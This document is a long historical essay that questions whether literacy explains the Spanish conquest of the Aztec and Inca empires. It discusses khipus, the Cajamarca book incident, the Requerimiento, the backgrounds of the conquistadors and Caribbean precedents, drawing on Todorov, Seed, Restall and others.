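Even if illiterate Spaniards had absorbed the habits of a literate society, as Todorov could reply, someone would still have to show how those habits affected the war. Greenblatt found no such connection. He accepts that Moctezuma made fatal mistakes and Cortés fewer, and that writing may have made the Spaniards more confident, but points out that confident people can be wrong. In his view, the Spaniards' real linguistic advantage was their interpreters. Moctezuma had nobody comparable to Aguilar and Malintzin, and there is no evidence that Malintzin could read.

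The Maya are a further problem for the argument about societies. Their script combined signs for words with signs for syllables and could record any sentence. By that argument, they should have been much better placed than the Mexica to understand the Spaniards. But the Spaniards conquered them too, although the last Maya kingdom held out until 1697. The Mapuche of southern Chile, who had no writing, kept their independence for longer.

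### Paintings and knotted cords

Todorov wrote that Aztec pictograms "note the experience, not the language". This fairly describes much Mexica writing, but not how useful it was. De Looze, in *The Renaissance Letter and the Encounter with the “New” World*, lists what the painted books held: records of tribute and feast days, divinatory calendars and counts of years. Scribes could also record names, sometimes by sound. For example, a scribe could write the Nahuatl ending *-tlan* ("place of") by drawing teeth, because the word for teeth is *tlantli*.

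Scribner and Cole used a similar principle in one of their tests. They showed people pictures of a chicken (*ti-ye* in Vai) and a paddle (*laa*) and asked what place the pictures stood for. The answer was the waterside. Vai readers were very good at such puzzles, but even people who could not read solved about half of them.

A Mexica painter could tell the court who had come, where, on what day and in what numbers. He could not easily record the exact words of an offer or its conditions, so a messenger had to remember them. This made delicate negotiations at a distance riskier. But messages to and from the Spaniards also had to pass through interpreters, and an exact text would not have prevented mistakes in translation.

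Andean officials kept records on khipus, which are main cords with other cords hanging from them. On most surviving examples, knots record numbers in base ten, with the units lowest on the cord and the tens and hundreds above them. This system suited censuses and tribute accounts better than the Roman numerals that many Spanish clerks still used. The colours and the direction of the twist may also have had meaning, but nobody can now read them with confidence.

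Scholars still do not know whether any khipus recorded stories or messages in words. In 2017 the anthropologist Sabine Hyland described a pair of khipus from the Peruvian village of Collata with 95 different cord signs, which might be enough for a script based on syllables or words. But villagers made these khipus in the eighteenth century, when Andeans had known the alphabet for two hundred years, so the pair is uncertain evidence for Inca practice.

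Spanish chroniclers said that only men of the Inca elite made khipus. Hyland, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this claim in *Stable isotope evidence for the participation of commoners in Inka khipu production* by analysing a khipu whose main cord was human hair. Khipu makers historically used hair as a kind of signature. The Art Newspaper (2025) dates the weaving to about 1498. Isotopes in the hair indicated that the person it came from lived on tubers and greens and ate very little of the meat and maize usual among the upper classes (Archaeology, *Lock of Hair May Change Knowledge About Inca Recordkeeping*, 2025).

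If the hair belonged to the maker, at least one commoner could make a khipu of high quality. One example doesn't show how many others could, and Manny Medrano, a khipu researcher at Harvard, says in WBHM's *A lock of hair may have just changed what we know* that he knows of no other Inca khipu with a main cord like this one. Still, the finding is a reason to be careful with Spanish statements about who in the Andes could keep records. The Incas had used these cords and messengers to govern an empire that stretched from Ecuador to northern Argentina.

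### Missing letters or missing contact?

Diamond argues that Pizarro could copy what Cortés had done in Mexico, whereas Atahualpa did not know that Mexico had fallen. He also argues that books gave Spaniards access to a vast store of human experience, and that Atahualpa might have been more suspicious with access to something similar. This argument about information does not require the Spaniards to have thought differently from anyone else.

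Townsend makes a related case for Mexico, counting the printing press among the technologies that mattered. In 1509 the Spanish Crown forbade its officials to hinder anyone from sending news of the Indies to Spain. *Burying the White Gods* also notes that in Book 12 of the Florentine Codex the Spaniards often ask for Moctezuma and demand to see his face, which no Mexica could have done with Charles V.

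In 1519 no printed book in Europe described the Aztec empire. Cortés learned about Moctezuma on the coast by talking to people through interpreters. Reading could also mislead. Columbus found support in his books for his belief that he had reached Asia.

Pizarro's knowledge of Mexico did not depend on reading either. Cortés's letters had been in print since the 1520s, but Pizarro could also have heard the story from veterans, or in Spain, where he obtained his licence for Peru in 1529 while Cortés was visiting. Nor did he need Mexico as a model for taking a ruler hostage. Covey (2019) notes in *Reading between the Lines at Cajamarca* that Pizarro's men knew the tactic from ballads about El Cid and other old heroes. They also had the recent examples of King Francis I of France, whom Spanish forces captured at Pavia in 1525, and Pope Clement VII, who surrendered during the sack of Rome in 1527.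 An illiterate man could know all these stories. Francis and Clement had access to books and were still captured, although neither was ambushed on a diplomatic visit, as Atahualpa was.

The most useful things Pizarro knew in 1532 were about the Andes. According to Covey, before Pizarro reached Cajamarca, coastal lords and Inca messengers told him that Huascar was the acknowledged ruler in Cuzco and that Atahualpa was his rival. Pizarro learned this by talking with people who had lived under the Incas.

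Atahualpa also had information about Pizarro. The two men exchanged messages while the Spaniards climbed into the highlands. The day before the meeting, Spanish horsemen visited Atahualpa's camp, brought him gifts and offered to fight his enemies. He offered them maize beer, which to an Inca meant they were now his subjects. His demand for compensation in the square shows that he also knew they had robbed and killed people on the way, but he badly misjudged what they intended to do next.

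A letter from a coastal governor in alphabetic Quechua (the Inca language) would hardly have corrected this mistake, since it would have contained the same facts that the messengers brought. A warning about Mexico might have corrected it, but there is no sign that anyone brought that news south, and anyone who did could have delivered it by word of mouth.

Moctezuma's painters and messengers could likewise tell him what they saw on the beach, but not what had happened on Hispaniola or how many more ships Spain could send. In Book 12 of the Florentine Codex, the first full report begins with iron armour, swords and lances, then describes the horses and finally the war dogs. This is believable even though it comes from the less reliable half of the book, because any competent observer would have mentioned these things.

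The Maya of Yucatán were better placed, because Gonzalo Guerrero, a castaway who refused to join Cortés, had lived among them since 1511. Díaz reports a claim that Guerrero urged them to attack the first Spanish expedition in 1517, which they did. If this is true, Guerrero could give the Maya a warning that Moctezuma and Atahualpa never received simply because he had grown up in Spain.

If the Mexica had had an alphabet but still no contact with Europe or the Caribbean, Moctezuma would have had to make the same decisions with the same information. News from Hispaniola might have changed his mind, but it could have reached him without an alphabet.

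Losing writing alone would have done the Spaniards greater damage, but mostly away from the fighting. The Crown would have struggled to license expeditions and govern colonies across an ocean, and Cortés could not have pleaded his case in such detail. Pilots also used charts and tables, so writing helped bring about the contact itself, although Polynesians settled islands across the Pacific without it.

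### Atahualpa and the book

The most famous encounter between an indigenous ruler and European writing took place in the square at Cajamarca on 16 November 1532. The Dominican friar Vicente de Valverde approached Atahualpa with a cross and a book and spoke to him through an interpreter, presumably delivering some version of the Requerimiento, the Spanish demand for submission. The book ended up on the ground, and the Spaniards attacked soon afterwards. *Failing to Marvel* (Seed 1991) compares the first widely read Spanish account with three later ones by writers of Andean descent.

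| Writer | Date | How the book reached the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Francisco de Jerez, notary to Pizarro's expedition | 1534 | Atahualpa strikes the friar's arm away, opens the book himself, shows no wonder at the letters and throws it five or six paces |
| Titu Cusi Yupanqui, Inca ruler in Vilcabamba and Atahualpa's nephew | 1570 | Atahualpa throws it down, angry because a Spaniard had poured his gift of maize beer on the ground |
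| Felipe Guaman Poma de Ayala, from a family of Andean lords | 1615 | Atahualpa leafs through it, complains that it does not speak to him and flings it away |
| Garcilaso de la Vega, son of a Spaniard and an Inca noblewoman | 1617 | The friar jumps up in alarm at a shout and drops it |

Seed's title comes from Jerez's complaint that Atahualpa did not marvel at the letters and paper "like other Indians". Jerez took this indifference for arrogance. Seed notes that Europeans reported people marvelling at writing in places as far apart as North Carolina, Brazil, Nigeria, Delhi and the South Pacific. These peoples had very little in common, so she thinks the reports were alike because of the Europeans, whose literate elites also expected awe from their illiterate neighbours at home. In Titu Cusi's version of the encounter, the book and the beer are both sacred objects, and each side throws the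 other's on the ground.

She deliberately sets aside the question of what really happened, and doubts that agreement between the accounts could settle it. The University of Stirling's *The Christian Book Episode* goes further and suggests that later writers may have copied the story from Jerez's account, the first, and that someone may have invented it to convince the emperor that the Andeans needed civilising. Copying from Jerez cannot be the whole explanation, because Pizarro's brother Hernando had already mentioned that the book was thrown in an official report of 1533. Hernando was also a conqueror, so his report makes the incident more likely but is weak evidence of Atahualpa's motive.

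Even in Jerez's version, the ability to read would probably not have helped Atahualpa. Writers disagree on whether the book was a Bible, a breviary or a work of theology, but it was probably in Latin. A highly educated visitor from China could not have read it either. Atahualpa moved on to what he understood perfectly well, that the Spaniards had mistreated his chiefs and taken cloth from his storehouses.

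The Spaniards had also prepared the attack before the friar spoke, so Atahualpa would probably have delayed it by only a few minutes if he had kissed the book. Covey describes how they put their guns on a platform in the square and hid horsemen in the surrounding buildings while their companions were still in Atahualpa's camp, offering him friendship.

Better translation might have mattered a little more. Garcilaso blames the young interpreter, Felipe, who supposedly explained the Trinity by saying that God was three plus one, making four. Seed remarks that this was about as reasonable as the doctrine itself, which the Church called a mystery. She doubts that a perfect translation would have resolved anything, since both sides would still have claimed the right to rule Peru.

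### A badge of civilisation

The book did help the Spaniards justify themselves. Pizarro's contract with the Crown required him to approach native rulers peacefully and explain Spain's Catholic mission, and the friar's speech let him say that he had done so. In Jerez's account, Pizarro takes up his sword immediately after hearing that Atahualpa had thrown the Scriptures on the ground, which makes the ambush look like a response to an insult. These justifications were meant for readers in Spain and did not influence the Incas in the square, who had no reason to recognise the contract or the Scriptures.

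Those readers were used to treating letters as a measure of humanity. De Looze quotes the Spanish humanist Juan Maldonado, who wrote in 1545 that letters alone prove that people are truly human. The French printer Geoffroy Tory had designed an alphabet in 1529 based on the proportions of an ideal male body. Sepúlveda counted the Indians' ignorance of writing as evidence that they were barbarous, and in the early seventeenth century the English compiler Samuel Purchas wrote of Europeans' "literall advantage" over other peoples. Todorov did not admire Sepúlveda, but he applied the same standard when he described societies with writing as more "advanced" than those without it.

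Walter Mignolo and Elizabeth Hill Boone, scholars of colonial Latin America, attacked this ranking in *Writing without Words* (1994), which they edited. Boone defined writing as any lasting, conventional marks that communicate specific ideas, whether or not they record speech. This definition includes musical scores, equations and Mexican painted books. In *The Darker Side of the Renaissance* (1995), Mignolo argued that Spaniards used the alphabet to subordinate indigenous ways of keeping records. De Looze thinks this account is too one-sided. He describes a long negotiation, visible in the glosses and translations of the books that indigenous artists and scribes made for Spanish patrons from the 1540s onwards.

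Mignolo and Boone are right that different kinds of record cannot be ranked on a single scale. An alphabet is better for preserving a speech word for word, while a khipu is better for adding up a province's tribute. But a wider definition of writing does not remove these differences, and the alphabet's ability to record speech became important after the war. Spanish courts and officials worked from documents, and Nahuas and Andeans who wanted land or privileges had to learn to produce them. Titu Cusi dictated his account to a priest because he hoped the Crown would recognise him as the lawful lord of Peru.

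The alphabet has also affected how historians judge the conquest. As Seed points out, they usually use "eyewitness testimony" to mean testimony that an eyewitness wrote down, and at first only the Spaniards could do that. Jerez published his account in Seville within two years of Cajamarca. The Spanish authorities never allowed anyone to print Titu Cusi's account or Guaman Poma's, and both remained unpublished until the twentieth century.

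## What the Spaniards had learned in Iberia, the Canaries and the Caribbean

The ambush at Cajamarca came from established Spanish practice rather than from a book. Pizarro had been in the Indies for thirty years by 1532, and since the 1490s Spaniards there had been inviting indigenous rulers to friendly meetings and then seizing or killing them. Matthew Restall argues in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* that Cortés's most admired moves in Mexico were standard practice too. If so, much of what Todorov took for Cortés's own command of signs was a routine Cortés had learned from older colonists.

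Restall (2016), in *Moses, Caesar, Hero, Anti-hero. The Posthumous Faces of Hernando Cortés*, points out that admirers and enemies of Cortés have agreed for five centuries that he was exceptional and in control. They even treat the divisions among the peoples of Mexico as his achievement, and scholars have debated whether he learned to "divide and rule" from Julius Caesar, the Bible or Machiavelli. Machiavelli's *The Prince* was not printed until 1532. An earlier version circulated in manuscript in 1512, but by then Cortés had spent eight years in the Caribbean, where he could have learned the tactic from his neighbours.

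### The steps of an expedition

Seven steps recur in Spanish conquests often enough to compare, although the Spaniards had no manual for conquering a country. Not every expedition took all seven, and the order varied.

| Step | Earlier cases | Cortés | Pizarro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence or legal pretext | Royal contracts for the Canary Islands, from 1478; the Requerimiento, from 1513 | Velázquez's commission, 1518; then an appeal to the king | Royal contract, 1529 |
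| Founding a town | Las Palmas, 1478; Santa Fe, outside Granada, 1491; Darién, 1510 | Veracruz, 1519 | San Miguel, on the Peruvian coast, 1532 |
| Finding interpreters | Islanders whom Columbus seized, 1492 | Aguilar and Malintzin, 1519 | Boys whom his men took from the coast in the 1520s |
| Seeking the ruler's local enemies | Granada, from 1483; Tenerife, 1494–96; Panama, about 1511 | Cempoala and Tlaxcala, 1519 | Huascar's supporters, 1532–33 |
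| Seizing the ruler | Gran Canaria, 1482; Caonabo on Hispaniola, about 1495 | Moctezuma, 1519 or 1520 | Atahualpa, 1532 |
| Display violence | Anacaona's nobles on Hispaniola, 1503; Hatuey in Cuba, 1512 | Cholula, 1519 | Executions of coastal lords, 1532 |
| Sharing out labour and tribute | Gold tribute on Hispaniola, 1495; grants of labour there, from 1503 | Grants from about 1522 | Grants from 1532 |

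The organisation of these companies came from the Reconquista, the centuries of war in which Christian kingdoms took Iberia from its Muslim rulers. *The Nature of the Conquest and the Conquistadors* (Hennessy 1993) describes how a leader obtained authority from the Crown and then recruited volunteers, often from his own region. The leading men shared the costs as partners. The Crown took a fifth of the plunder and the company divided the rest, with a double share for anyone who brought a horse. The men earned nothing until they took plunder, which may explain some of their persistence without any appeal to character.

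Spaniards also had an old habit of attacking first and getting approval later. Fabian (2024), in *Global Conquistadors*, recalls that the Marquis of Cádiz started the war for Granada in 1482 by storming the fortress of Alhama with his private forces. In 1497 the Duke of Medina Sidonia sent his own army across the strait and took Melilla, in Morocco. When Cortés defied the governor of Cuba, he was gambling that the king would accept a profitable conquest after the event, as Spanish kings had done before.

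Grunberg, in *El universo de los conquistadores*, calls founding a town a legal and political act that confirmed possession of the land and established Spanish authority over the region. At Veracruz, in July 1519, it also freed Cortés from Velázquez, because the new town's council could appoint him captain in the king's name. This was clever, but colonists at Darién, in what is now Colombia near the Panama border, had done something very similar in 1510. They decided that they were outside their absent governor's territory, elected their own council and got rid of the deputy he had left in command. Cortés founded a second town, Segura de la Frontera, near Tepeaca in August 1520, mainly for military reasons.

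Unlike many earlier commanders, Cortés concluded that there could be no conquest without settlement. In the Caribbean, Hennessy writes, colonists had put settlement second to quick profits from gold, which they made indigenous slaves pan. Grunberg describes a split in Cortés's army between friends of Velázquez, who had good estates or mines in Cuba and wanted to take some gold home, and poorer men who hoped to stay. Cortés later rewarded many of the poorer men with encomiendas, grants of the tribute and labour of particular indigenous communities, which cost the Crown nothing. He had held an encomienda himself in the islands.

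### Taking the ruler

Cortés and Pizarro became famous for seizing rulers, but Spaniards had already used the tactic in Granada and the Canaries. In April 1483 Andalusian lords captured Boabdil, the young ruler of Granada, in battle near Lucena. King Ferdinand released him in return for tribute, hostages and a promise of loyalty, so that Boabdil could keep fighting his own father and uncle for the throne. On Gran Canaria, Spaniards captured the ruler of Gáldar in 1482 and sent him to Castile, where he accepted baptism. He returned as their ally and helped bring about the other islanders' surrender. In 1493 Alonso de Lugo invited Tanausú, the last chief resisting him on La Palma, to a parley and took him prisoner.

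*First Conquests*, a lecture outline from Tennessee State University, puts seizing the cacique, or local ruler, first in the pattern that the Caribbean set for later conquests. One of Columbus's captains, Alonso de Ojeda, captured Caonabo, a powerful cacique of Hispaniola, in about 1495. In a story that may be embellished, Las Casas tells how Ojeda brought Caonabo a pair of polished manacles, said that the kings of Castile wore such ornaments, put them on him while he sat on Ojeda's horse, and rode off with him.

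In 1503 Nicolás de Ovando, the governor of Hispaniola, visited Caonabo's widow Anacaona, who ruled the west of the island and welcomed him with feasting and dances. According to Las Casas, Ovando invited her nobles into a large house, where his men tied them up and burned more than eighty of them alive. Ovando hanged Anacaona. Pizarro had probably come to the island in Ovando's fleet the year before, and Cortés arrived the year after. Pizarro later went to Darién, where his commander Vasco Núñez de Balboa seized a cacique called Careta in about 1511, released him, and helped him attack a neighbouring ruler.

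These cases have much in common with Cajamarca, but the captors wanted different things, so a Spaniard who had learned to seize rulers still had to decide what to do with them. Ferdinand gained by releasing his captive, and Ovando by leaving nobody alive to lead a revolt. Pizarro needed Atahualpa alive for eight months while the ransom came in.

The practice could also go badly wrong. Alvarado's attack on the festival of Toxcatl in 1520 resembled Ovando's killings on Hispaniola in 1503. Both men attacked nobles who had been entertaining them, and both said they had feared a plot. Ovando's killings broke the resistance of the western chiefs within months, but Alvarado's set off the revolt that drove the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan. Alvarado had spent about ten years in the Caribbean and may have learned the wrong lesson there for a city of that size.

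It is harder to establish what Pizarro learned from the conquest of Mexico than popular histories suggest. Cortés's success must have helped Pizarro find partners in Panama in the 1520s and win a contract at court in 1529, so he set out with the royal authority that Cortés had to plead for afterwards. Pizarro already knew from Panama how useful a captive ruler could be. He also did not follow Cortés's example very closely at Cajamarca, where he attacked the day after he arrived, whereas Cortés lived in Moctezuma's city for months.

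Cañizares-Esguerra observes that histories of the conquest, from Cortés's second letter onwards, assumed that Cortés entered Tenochtitlan hoping to capture Moctezuma and rule through him. Restall rejects this assumption. If Moctezuma was not arrested until April 1520, anyone who learned from the printed letter to seize a ruler in the first week was copying a story that Cortés had invented for the king.

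The capture did not by itself give the Spaniards control of Peru. Covey contrasts Prescott and the historian John Hemming, who cautiously treated Cajamarca as one important moment in a drawn-out conquest, with Diamond, who treats it as a battle that changed the world.

### Few soldiers, and none from Granada

Hardly any of the conquistadors were old enough to be veterans of the war against the Moors. Fabian uses a mean age of 25.6 for Cortés's company, so the average man was born a year or two after Granada surrendered in January 1492. Cortés himself was about seven when it surrendered. Fabian traced the careers of men who fought on several of Spain's frontiers and found nobody in the company who had served in Granada or the Canaries.

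He did find 24 men who had fought in Italy, North Africa, Flanders or the Mediterranean, 20 of them in Italy. They made up 1.1 per cent of the roughly 2,200 Spaniards who took part in the war, but historians can name only about 1,200 of those, so 2 per cent would be a fairer figure. There may have been more such veterans. In January 1518 Alonso de Zuazo, the governor of Santo Domingo, reported that soldiers were arriving in large numbers and that nearly all of them had served in Italy under Gonzalo Fernández de Córdoba, Spain's most celebrated general. Either Zuazo exaggerated or most of these men went somewhere other than Mexico.

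Fabian argues that the few known veterans mattered more than their number suggests, because Cortés gave them command of guns and brigantines and they trained other men. One of them, Diego de Marmolejo, had fought along the North African coast for ten years before a shipwreck in 1519, and he reached Mexico in time for the siege. The argument is reasonable for the siege, where artillery and ships mattered a great deal, but weaker for the march inland and the first months in Tenochtitlan, where Cortés needed diplomacy more than gunnery. Veterans could also fail, since the catapult that did not work came from a man who had served in Italy.

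Grunberg (2021), in *Orígenes y perfil social de los conquistadores*, counts about 2,100 conquerors of Mexico and has identified more than 1,250. He could establish a trade for only 12 per cent of them, so the proportions are rough:

- More than a third were sailors or pilots.
- About 30 per cent were merchants or craftsmen, such as blacksmiths, carpenters and tailors.
- Nearly 16 per cent called themselves soldiers, but only 1 per cent had come from real European armies.
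- About 12 per cent were notaries or clerks.

He thinks peasants made up much of the force, though the records seldom list them as such. Only about 6 per cent were hidalgos, or lesser nobles. In his other study, 28 per cent were under twenty, many of them ship's boys and pages, and 8 per cent were over forty.

Grunberg's dates of departure are harder to reconcile with the idea that long practice explains the conquest. Two thirds of the men left Spain between 1517 and 1519, and few had gone before 1510. So when Cortés sailed from Cuba in February 1519, most of the eventual conquerors had at most two years' experience of the Indies, and some had none. These figures include the men who came with Narváez and later fleets, so Cortés's original company may have been more experienced. But whatever the Spaniards had learned since 1492 was known mainly to a minority, including Cortés, who had been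 in the islands for fifteen years.

The men who captured Atahualpa had been in the Indies longer. Hennessy, citing James Lockhart's study, reports that half of the 168 were veterans of the Indies and that the only professional soldier was a Greek gunner, Pedro de Candia. The rest included notaries, tailors, coopers and trumpeters. Lockhart concluded from this range of occupations that the band represented Spanish society. Burkett, in *Two Approaches to Peruvian History*, objects that it contained no great nobles, peasants or women, and compares it to Noah's ark, which did not represent a world with "many more ants than lions". Her criticism does not affect Lockhart's finding that these were mostly literate commoners and minor hidalgos who had learned to fight in America.

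The conquistadors learned from the earlier war in Spain indirectly, through contracts, the royal fifth, ballads and a few senior men. The best link is Pedrarias Dávila, who fought at Granada and in North Africa before the Crown made him governor in Panama in 1513. Pizarro served under him there for years. Fabian also thinks that raiding and bargaining on the border with Granada gave southern Spaniards military and diplomatic training, but fewer than a third of the men whose origins Grunberg traced came from Andalusia. At 29, a typical age among Fabian's veterans, even a man from Seville would have been a toddler when that border disappeared.

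### Twenty-seven years against one

Columbus met people of the Caribbean in October 1492, and *Old World Princes And New World Potentates* mentions a cacique who came aboard his flagship on 18 December. Spaniards had been dealing with indigenous rulers for nearly twenty-seven years when Cortés landed in Mexico. The Mexica had traded briefly with Grijalva's ships in 1518 and knew of one other expedition, from the year before. Nobody at their court had lived among Spaniards.

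This difference in experience explains much that can look like a difference in thinking. A Spaniard who had seen Hispaniola or Cuba expected to meet strangers with rulers, tribute and enemies, and knew he would need an interpreter to talk to them. Moctezuma had to work out from a few sightings whether the newcomers were traders, envoys or raiders, when in the Spaniards' own world the same men could be all three.

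Still, Spaniards with this experience did not always succeed. Narváez had helped conquer Jamaica and Cuba and had far more practice as a commander than Cortés, who defeated him in one night. In 1517 Francisco Hernández de Córdoba, another settler from Cuba, lost about half his men to the Maya of Yucatán and died of his wounds. The conquest of Yucatán took some forty years, by Hennessy's count, as did the war against the nomadic Chichimecs north of Mexico, which the Spaniards ended by conciliation. Most expeditions into the South American forests in search of El Dorado ended in hunger and attacks with poisoned arrows. In 1534 Alvarado led 500 Spaniards and 4,000 indigenous Guatemalans over the Andes towards Quito. Fabian records that nearly a hundred of the Spaniards froze to death and that a rival had reached the city first.

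The usual steps worked best against societies with an obvious ruler, a habit of paying tribute and resentful neighbours, and much less well against people who had no single lord to capture. Cortés and Pizarro look like masters of a reliable method partly because readers have forgotten most of the other expeditions. Restall makes a similar point about Cortés. He estimates that around two thirds of the Spanish invaders of Mexico died, and suggests that Cortés's most remarkable achievement was to survive.

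Cortés may still have been better than his rivals. In Dyck's summary, Stefan Rinke credits him with charisma and a talent for organisation, but also calls him a "typical representative" of the hidalgos who went to the Indies to improve their position. Both descriptions can be true. Even when there were precedents to follow, choosing the right move was not easy, and few commanders of any nation could have turned Narváez's army to their own use.

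### Is learning from experience a cognitive advantage?

A defender of Spanish superiority could say that learning is itself a cognitive skill. Over twenty-seven years in the Caribbean, the Spaniards noticed what worked, remembered it and applied it to people they had never met. Cortés's view of settlement is a fair example, because he based it on having seen gold-hunting ruin the islands.

Many other Spaniards had watched the same ruin, however, and the friends of Velázquez in Cortés's own army still wanted to collect gold and leave. We can therefore infer very little about Spaniards as a people from Cortés's conclusion. The colonists also learned little from the suffering they caused. They took the encomienda from Hispaniola to Cuba while the people of Hispaniola were dying under it, and then to Mexico and Peru.

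A better version of the argument is about institutions. Spain had courts that kept contracts, ports where veterans met newcomers, and a Crown that rewarded success, so a tactic that worked on one island could spread to the next. This gave the Spaniards a real advantage, though they were no quicker-witted than their opponents. The Aztec empire also passed on what it learned about its Mexican enemies, but it had no earlier experience of Spaniards to draw on.

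To show that Spaniards learned better, and not just earlier, one would have to compare them with indigenous people who had known Europeans for about as long. In the Caribbean, war and disease after contact killed most of the people who could have provided that comparison. Hatuey, a cacique from Hispaniola, is one suggestive case from before Cortés had held any command. He crossed to Cuba ahead of the Spaniards and, according to Las Casas, showed the people there a basket of gold, told them it was the god the Christians worshipped, and urged them to resist. When Velázquez landed in 1511, Hatuey avoided open battle and attacked from the hills. The Spaniards took about three months to catch him, and burned him alive.

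## Spanish ritual, chivalric reading and misjudgment

Spaniards in the conquest looked for signs from heaven, recited set speeches and misjudged their opponents, sometimes with serious consequences. Todorov's account obscures this likeness to the Aztecs. His Cortés uses religion as a tool and gets his answers from people, and is nearly as worldly as the Christians Hatuey described when he told the people of Cuba that gold was their god. Todorov argues that the Aztecs misjudged the Spaniards because they looked to heaven for answers and relied on inherited speeches.

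### Signs from heaven

Todorov argues that Columbus decided in advance what he would find and read nature accordingly. He cites passages in which Columbus saw signs of land almost daily from 17 September 1492, including floating weed, a bank of cloud, drizzle without wind, seabirds and a whale, though he did not reach land until 12 October. Columbus also hoped that his profits would pay for a crusade. He wrote in his journal that he had asked Ferdinand and Isabella to spend them all on conquering Jerusalem, and that they had laughed and said the idea pleased them. Ten years later he told the pope that he had promised the monarchs 100,000 foot soldiers and 10,000 horsemen for the crusade.

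On his third voyage Columbus concluded, correctly, that he had found a continent, and he gave three reasons. The sea was fresh a long way from shore, so a very large river must flow into it. The Book of Esdras taught that six parts of the world were dry land and only one was water. Some Caribs had also told him so. Only the first reason was sound, and Todorov thinks Columbus probably understood nothing the Caribs said.

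Yet Columbus could manipulate people when he had to. In 1504 he was stranded on Jamaica, and the islanders would no longer give him food for free. Knowing that a lunar eclipse was due, he threatened to steal the moon, and they fed him. Todorov tells the story to show how well Columbus knew the stars, but it is just as good an example of the trickery Todorov treats as Cortés's speciality. Columbus's certainty also helped him. In a passage that Grützmacher quotes, Todorov concedes that other sailors had not dared to take the same route because they lacked that certainty.

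Chroniclers also reported saints on the battlefield. Gómara wrote that the apostle James or Peter had fought on a grey horse against the Maya of Tabasco in March 1519. Díaz, who was there, replied that perhaps he was too great a sinner to see an apostle, and that the rider he saw was Francisco de Morla on a chestnut horse. He added that he had never heard any of the men mention a vision until he read Gómara's book. The apostle's appearance is no better attested than the omens in Book 12 of the Florentine Codex. Both kinds of story show how people explained the war decades later, but they are weak evidence of what anyone decided at the time.

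Cortés's own letters are better evidence. Historians of the conquest have long noticed how often he thanks God for a victory, and *Signos, presagios y maravillas* warns against treating this as folklore, because the Spaniards felt that they belonged to a chosen people. On a night raid in Tlaxcala, five horses collapsed, and his men took it as a bad sign and wanted to turn back. Cortés told the king that he went on because he considered God to be above nature. Olivier (2006), in *Indios y españoles frente a prácticas adivinatorias y presagios durante la conquista*, collects this and other cases in which Cortés disregarded omens. They support Todorov's view that Cortés did not let signs stop him. But Cortés gave a religious reason for going on, and his men, who were just as Spanish, wanted to heed the omen.

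Some Spaniards took Aztec omens seriously. Pedro de los Ríos, a friar who wrote notes on a painted Mexican manuscript, accepted that years named 1 Rabbit brought hunger or death, citing the hard frosts of 1558 as evidence. He asked any good astrologer to look up which stars or planets came together in those years.

### A speech for the notary

The Requerimiento, the demand for submission that Spaniards read out before attacking, is the clearest case of Spanish ritual speech. The jurist Juan López de Palacios Rubios drafted it about 1513. It begins with the creation of the world, then states that God put Saint Peter in charge of all mankind and that a later pope gave the hearers' lands to the rulers of Castile. It allows the hearers time to consider, but warns that if they refuse to accept the Church and the king, the Spaniards will make war on them, enslave them with their wives and children,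 and hold them responsible for the deaths. At the end, the speaker asks the notary for a signed record.

Spaniards first used the Requerimiento in 1514, on the coast of what is now Colombia. The chronicler Gonzalo Fernández de Oviedo carried the paper into a village and found nobody there. By his own account, he suggested to the commander that they keep it until they had an Indian in a cage, who could learn it at his leisure, and everyone laughed. Las Casas said he did not know whether to laugh or cry. When two indigenous men had its argument explained to them in 1515, they answered that the pope must have been drunk to give away land that was not his. Michael Wood, who tells this last story in the London Review of Books, observes that the words had to be spoken whether or not anyone understood them, and that a notary was the only person always present.

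Columbus had used similar logic in 1492, when he took possession of islands for the Crown and noted that nobody had contradicted him. Patricia Seed, in *Ceremonies of Possession* (1995), compares how five European powers claimed land in the Americas. The English relied on houses and fences, the French on processions in which local people seemed to consent, the Portuguese on measurements of latitude, and the Dutch on maps and descriptions. Only the Spaniards relied mainly on a speech, which Seed traces to the summons that Muslim armies in Iberia had given before a holy war. Each nation found the others' ceremonies absurd, so the Nahuas were not alone if the Spanish one baffled them.

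Cortés followed legal formalities even under attack. In his second letter he describes having his demands for peace interpreted before a notary while Tlaxcalans were shooting at him, and says that the longer he went on, the harder they attacked. In Tabasco he took possession by cutting a large tree three times with his sword and offering to fight anyone who objected. Díaz recalled that the friends of Governor Velázquez did object, because Cortés had claimed the land for the king and left Velázquez out.

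Todorov criticized Aztec ritual speech for leaving people helpless in new situations. The Requerimiento did not have this effect on the Spaniards, who had usually already decided to attack, and reading it took only a few minutes. In this they differed from Moctezuma's court as Todorov describes it, though less so if Mexica rulers also adjusted the calendar to suit their plans. The Spanish case shows that people can recite a fixed text to strangers who cannot understand it and still adapt quickly in everything else.

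### The night Botello chose

In June 1520, while the Mexica were besieging the Spaniards in the palace in Tenochtitlan, an astrologer among the Spaniards named Blas Botello announced that they must leave the city on the night of 30 June or none of them would survive. Botello knew Latin and had lived in Rome. Some of his companions called him a necromancer, and others thought he had a "familiar", meaning a pact with the Devil. According to one chronicler, he had earlier told Cortés that a night attack would defeat Narváez.

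They left that night. Olivier sets out what the chroniclers wrote about why, and they disagree.

| Writer | Botello's part in the decision |
|---|---|
| Cortés | None; his men begged him to leave, and most were wounded |
| Díaz | None; captains and soldiers agreed on it together |
| Aguilar, a soldier who became a friar | Gave the warning, but Cortés said not to believe him because he must be a sorcerer |
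| Gómara | Had named the hour; whether or not the men believed him, they agreed to go |
| Oviedo | Cortés chose to believe him, but more probably saw for himself that he had to go |
| Cano, Zorita, Torquemada, Cervantes de Salazar | Persuaded Cortés or chose the time |

Zorita adds that Cortés took the vanguard and gave Alvarado the rear because Botello had said the rear would be dangerous. Olivier thinks it is extremely difficult to establish what happened, and suspects that Cortés's attitude to such predictions varied with the circumstances.

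Cortés's silence proves little, since he could hardly tell a Catholic emperor that he had timed a retreat on a necromancer's advice. Juan Cano, who gave the opposing account, was Cortés's enemy. The garrison was short of food and had to leave soon anyway, so Botello at most chose the night and the hour. That choice could still have mattered, since Cano said that 270 men in other quarters never heard about the departure and stayed behind, as can happen when an army leaves in a hurry.

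Two Polish scholars, Ryszard Tomicki and Robert Sadowski, have reconstructed the sky for that night and believe Botello picked the least bad moment available. The Moon's position had improved, a favourable sign was rising for another half hour, and within twelve hours the Moon would meet Saturn, which was considered very unlucky. The reconstruction is ingenious, but an astrologer who looks long enough can find a favourable sign on almost any night. The papers that survivors found in Botello's baggage also look more like the casting of lots than like astrology. In them he asked whether he would die in this war at the hands of "these Indian dogs", and got the answers no, yes and no. He also asked whether his horse would be killed and got the answer yes, and both he and the horse died on the causeway.

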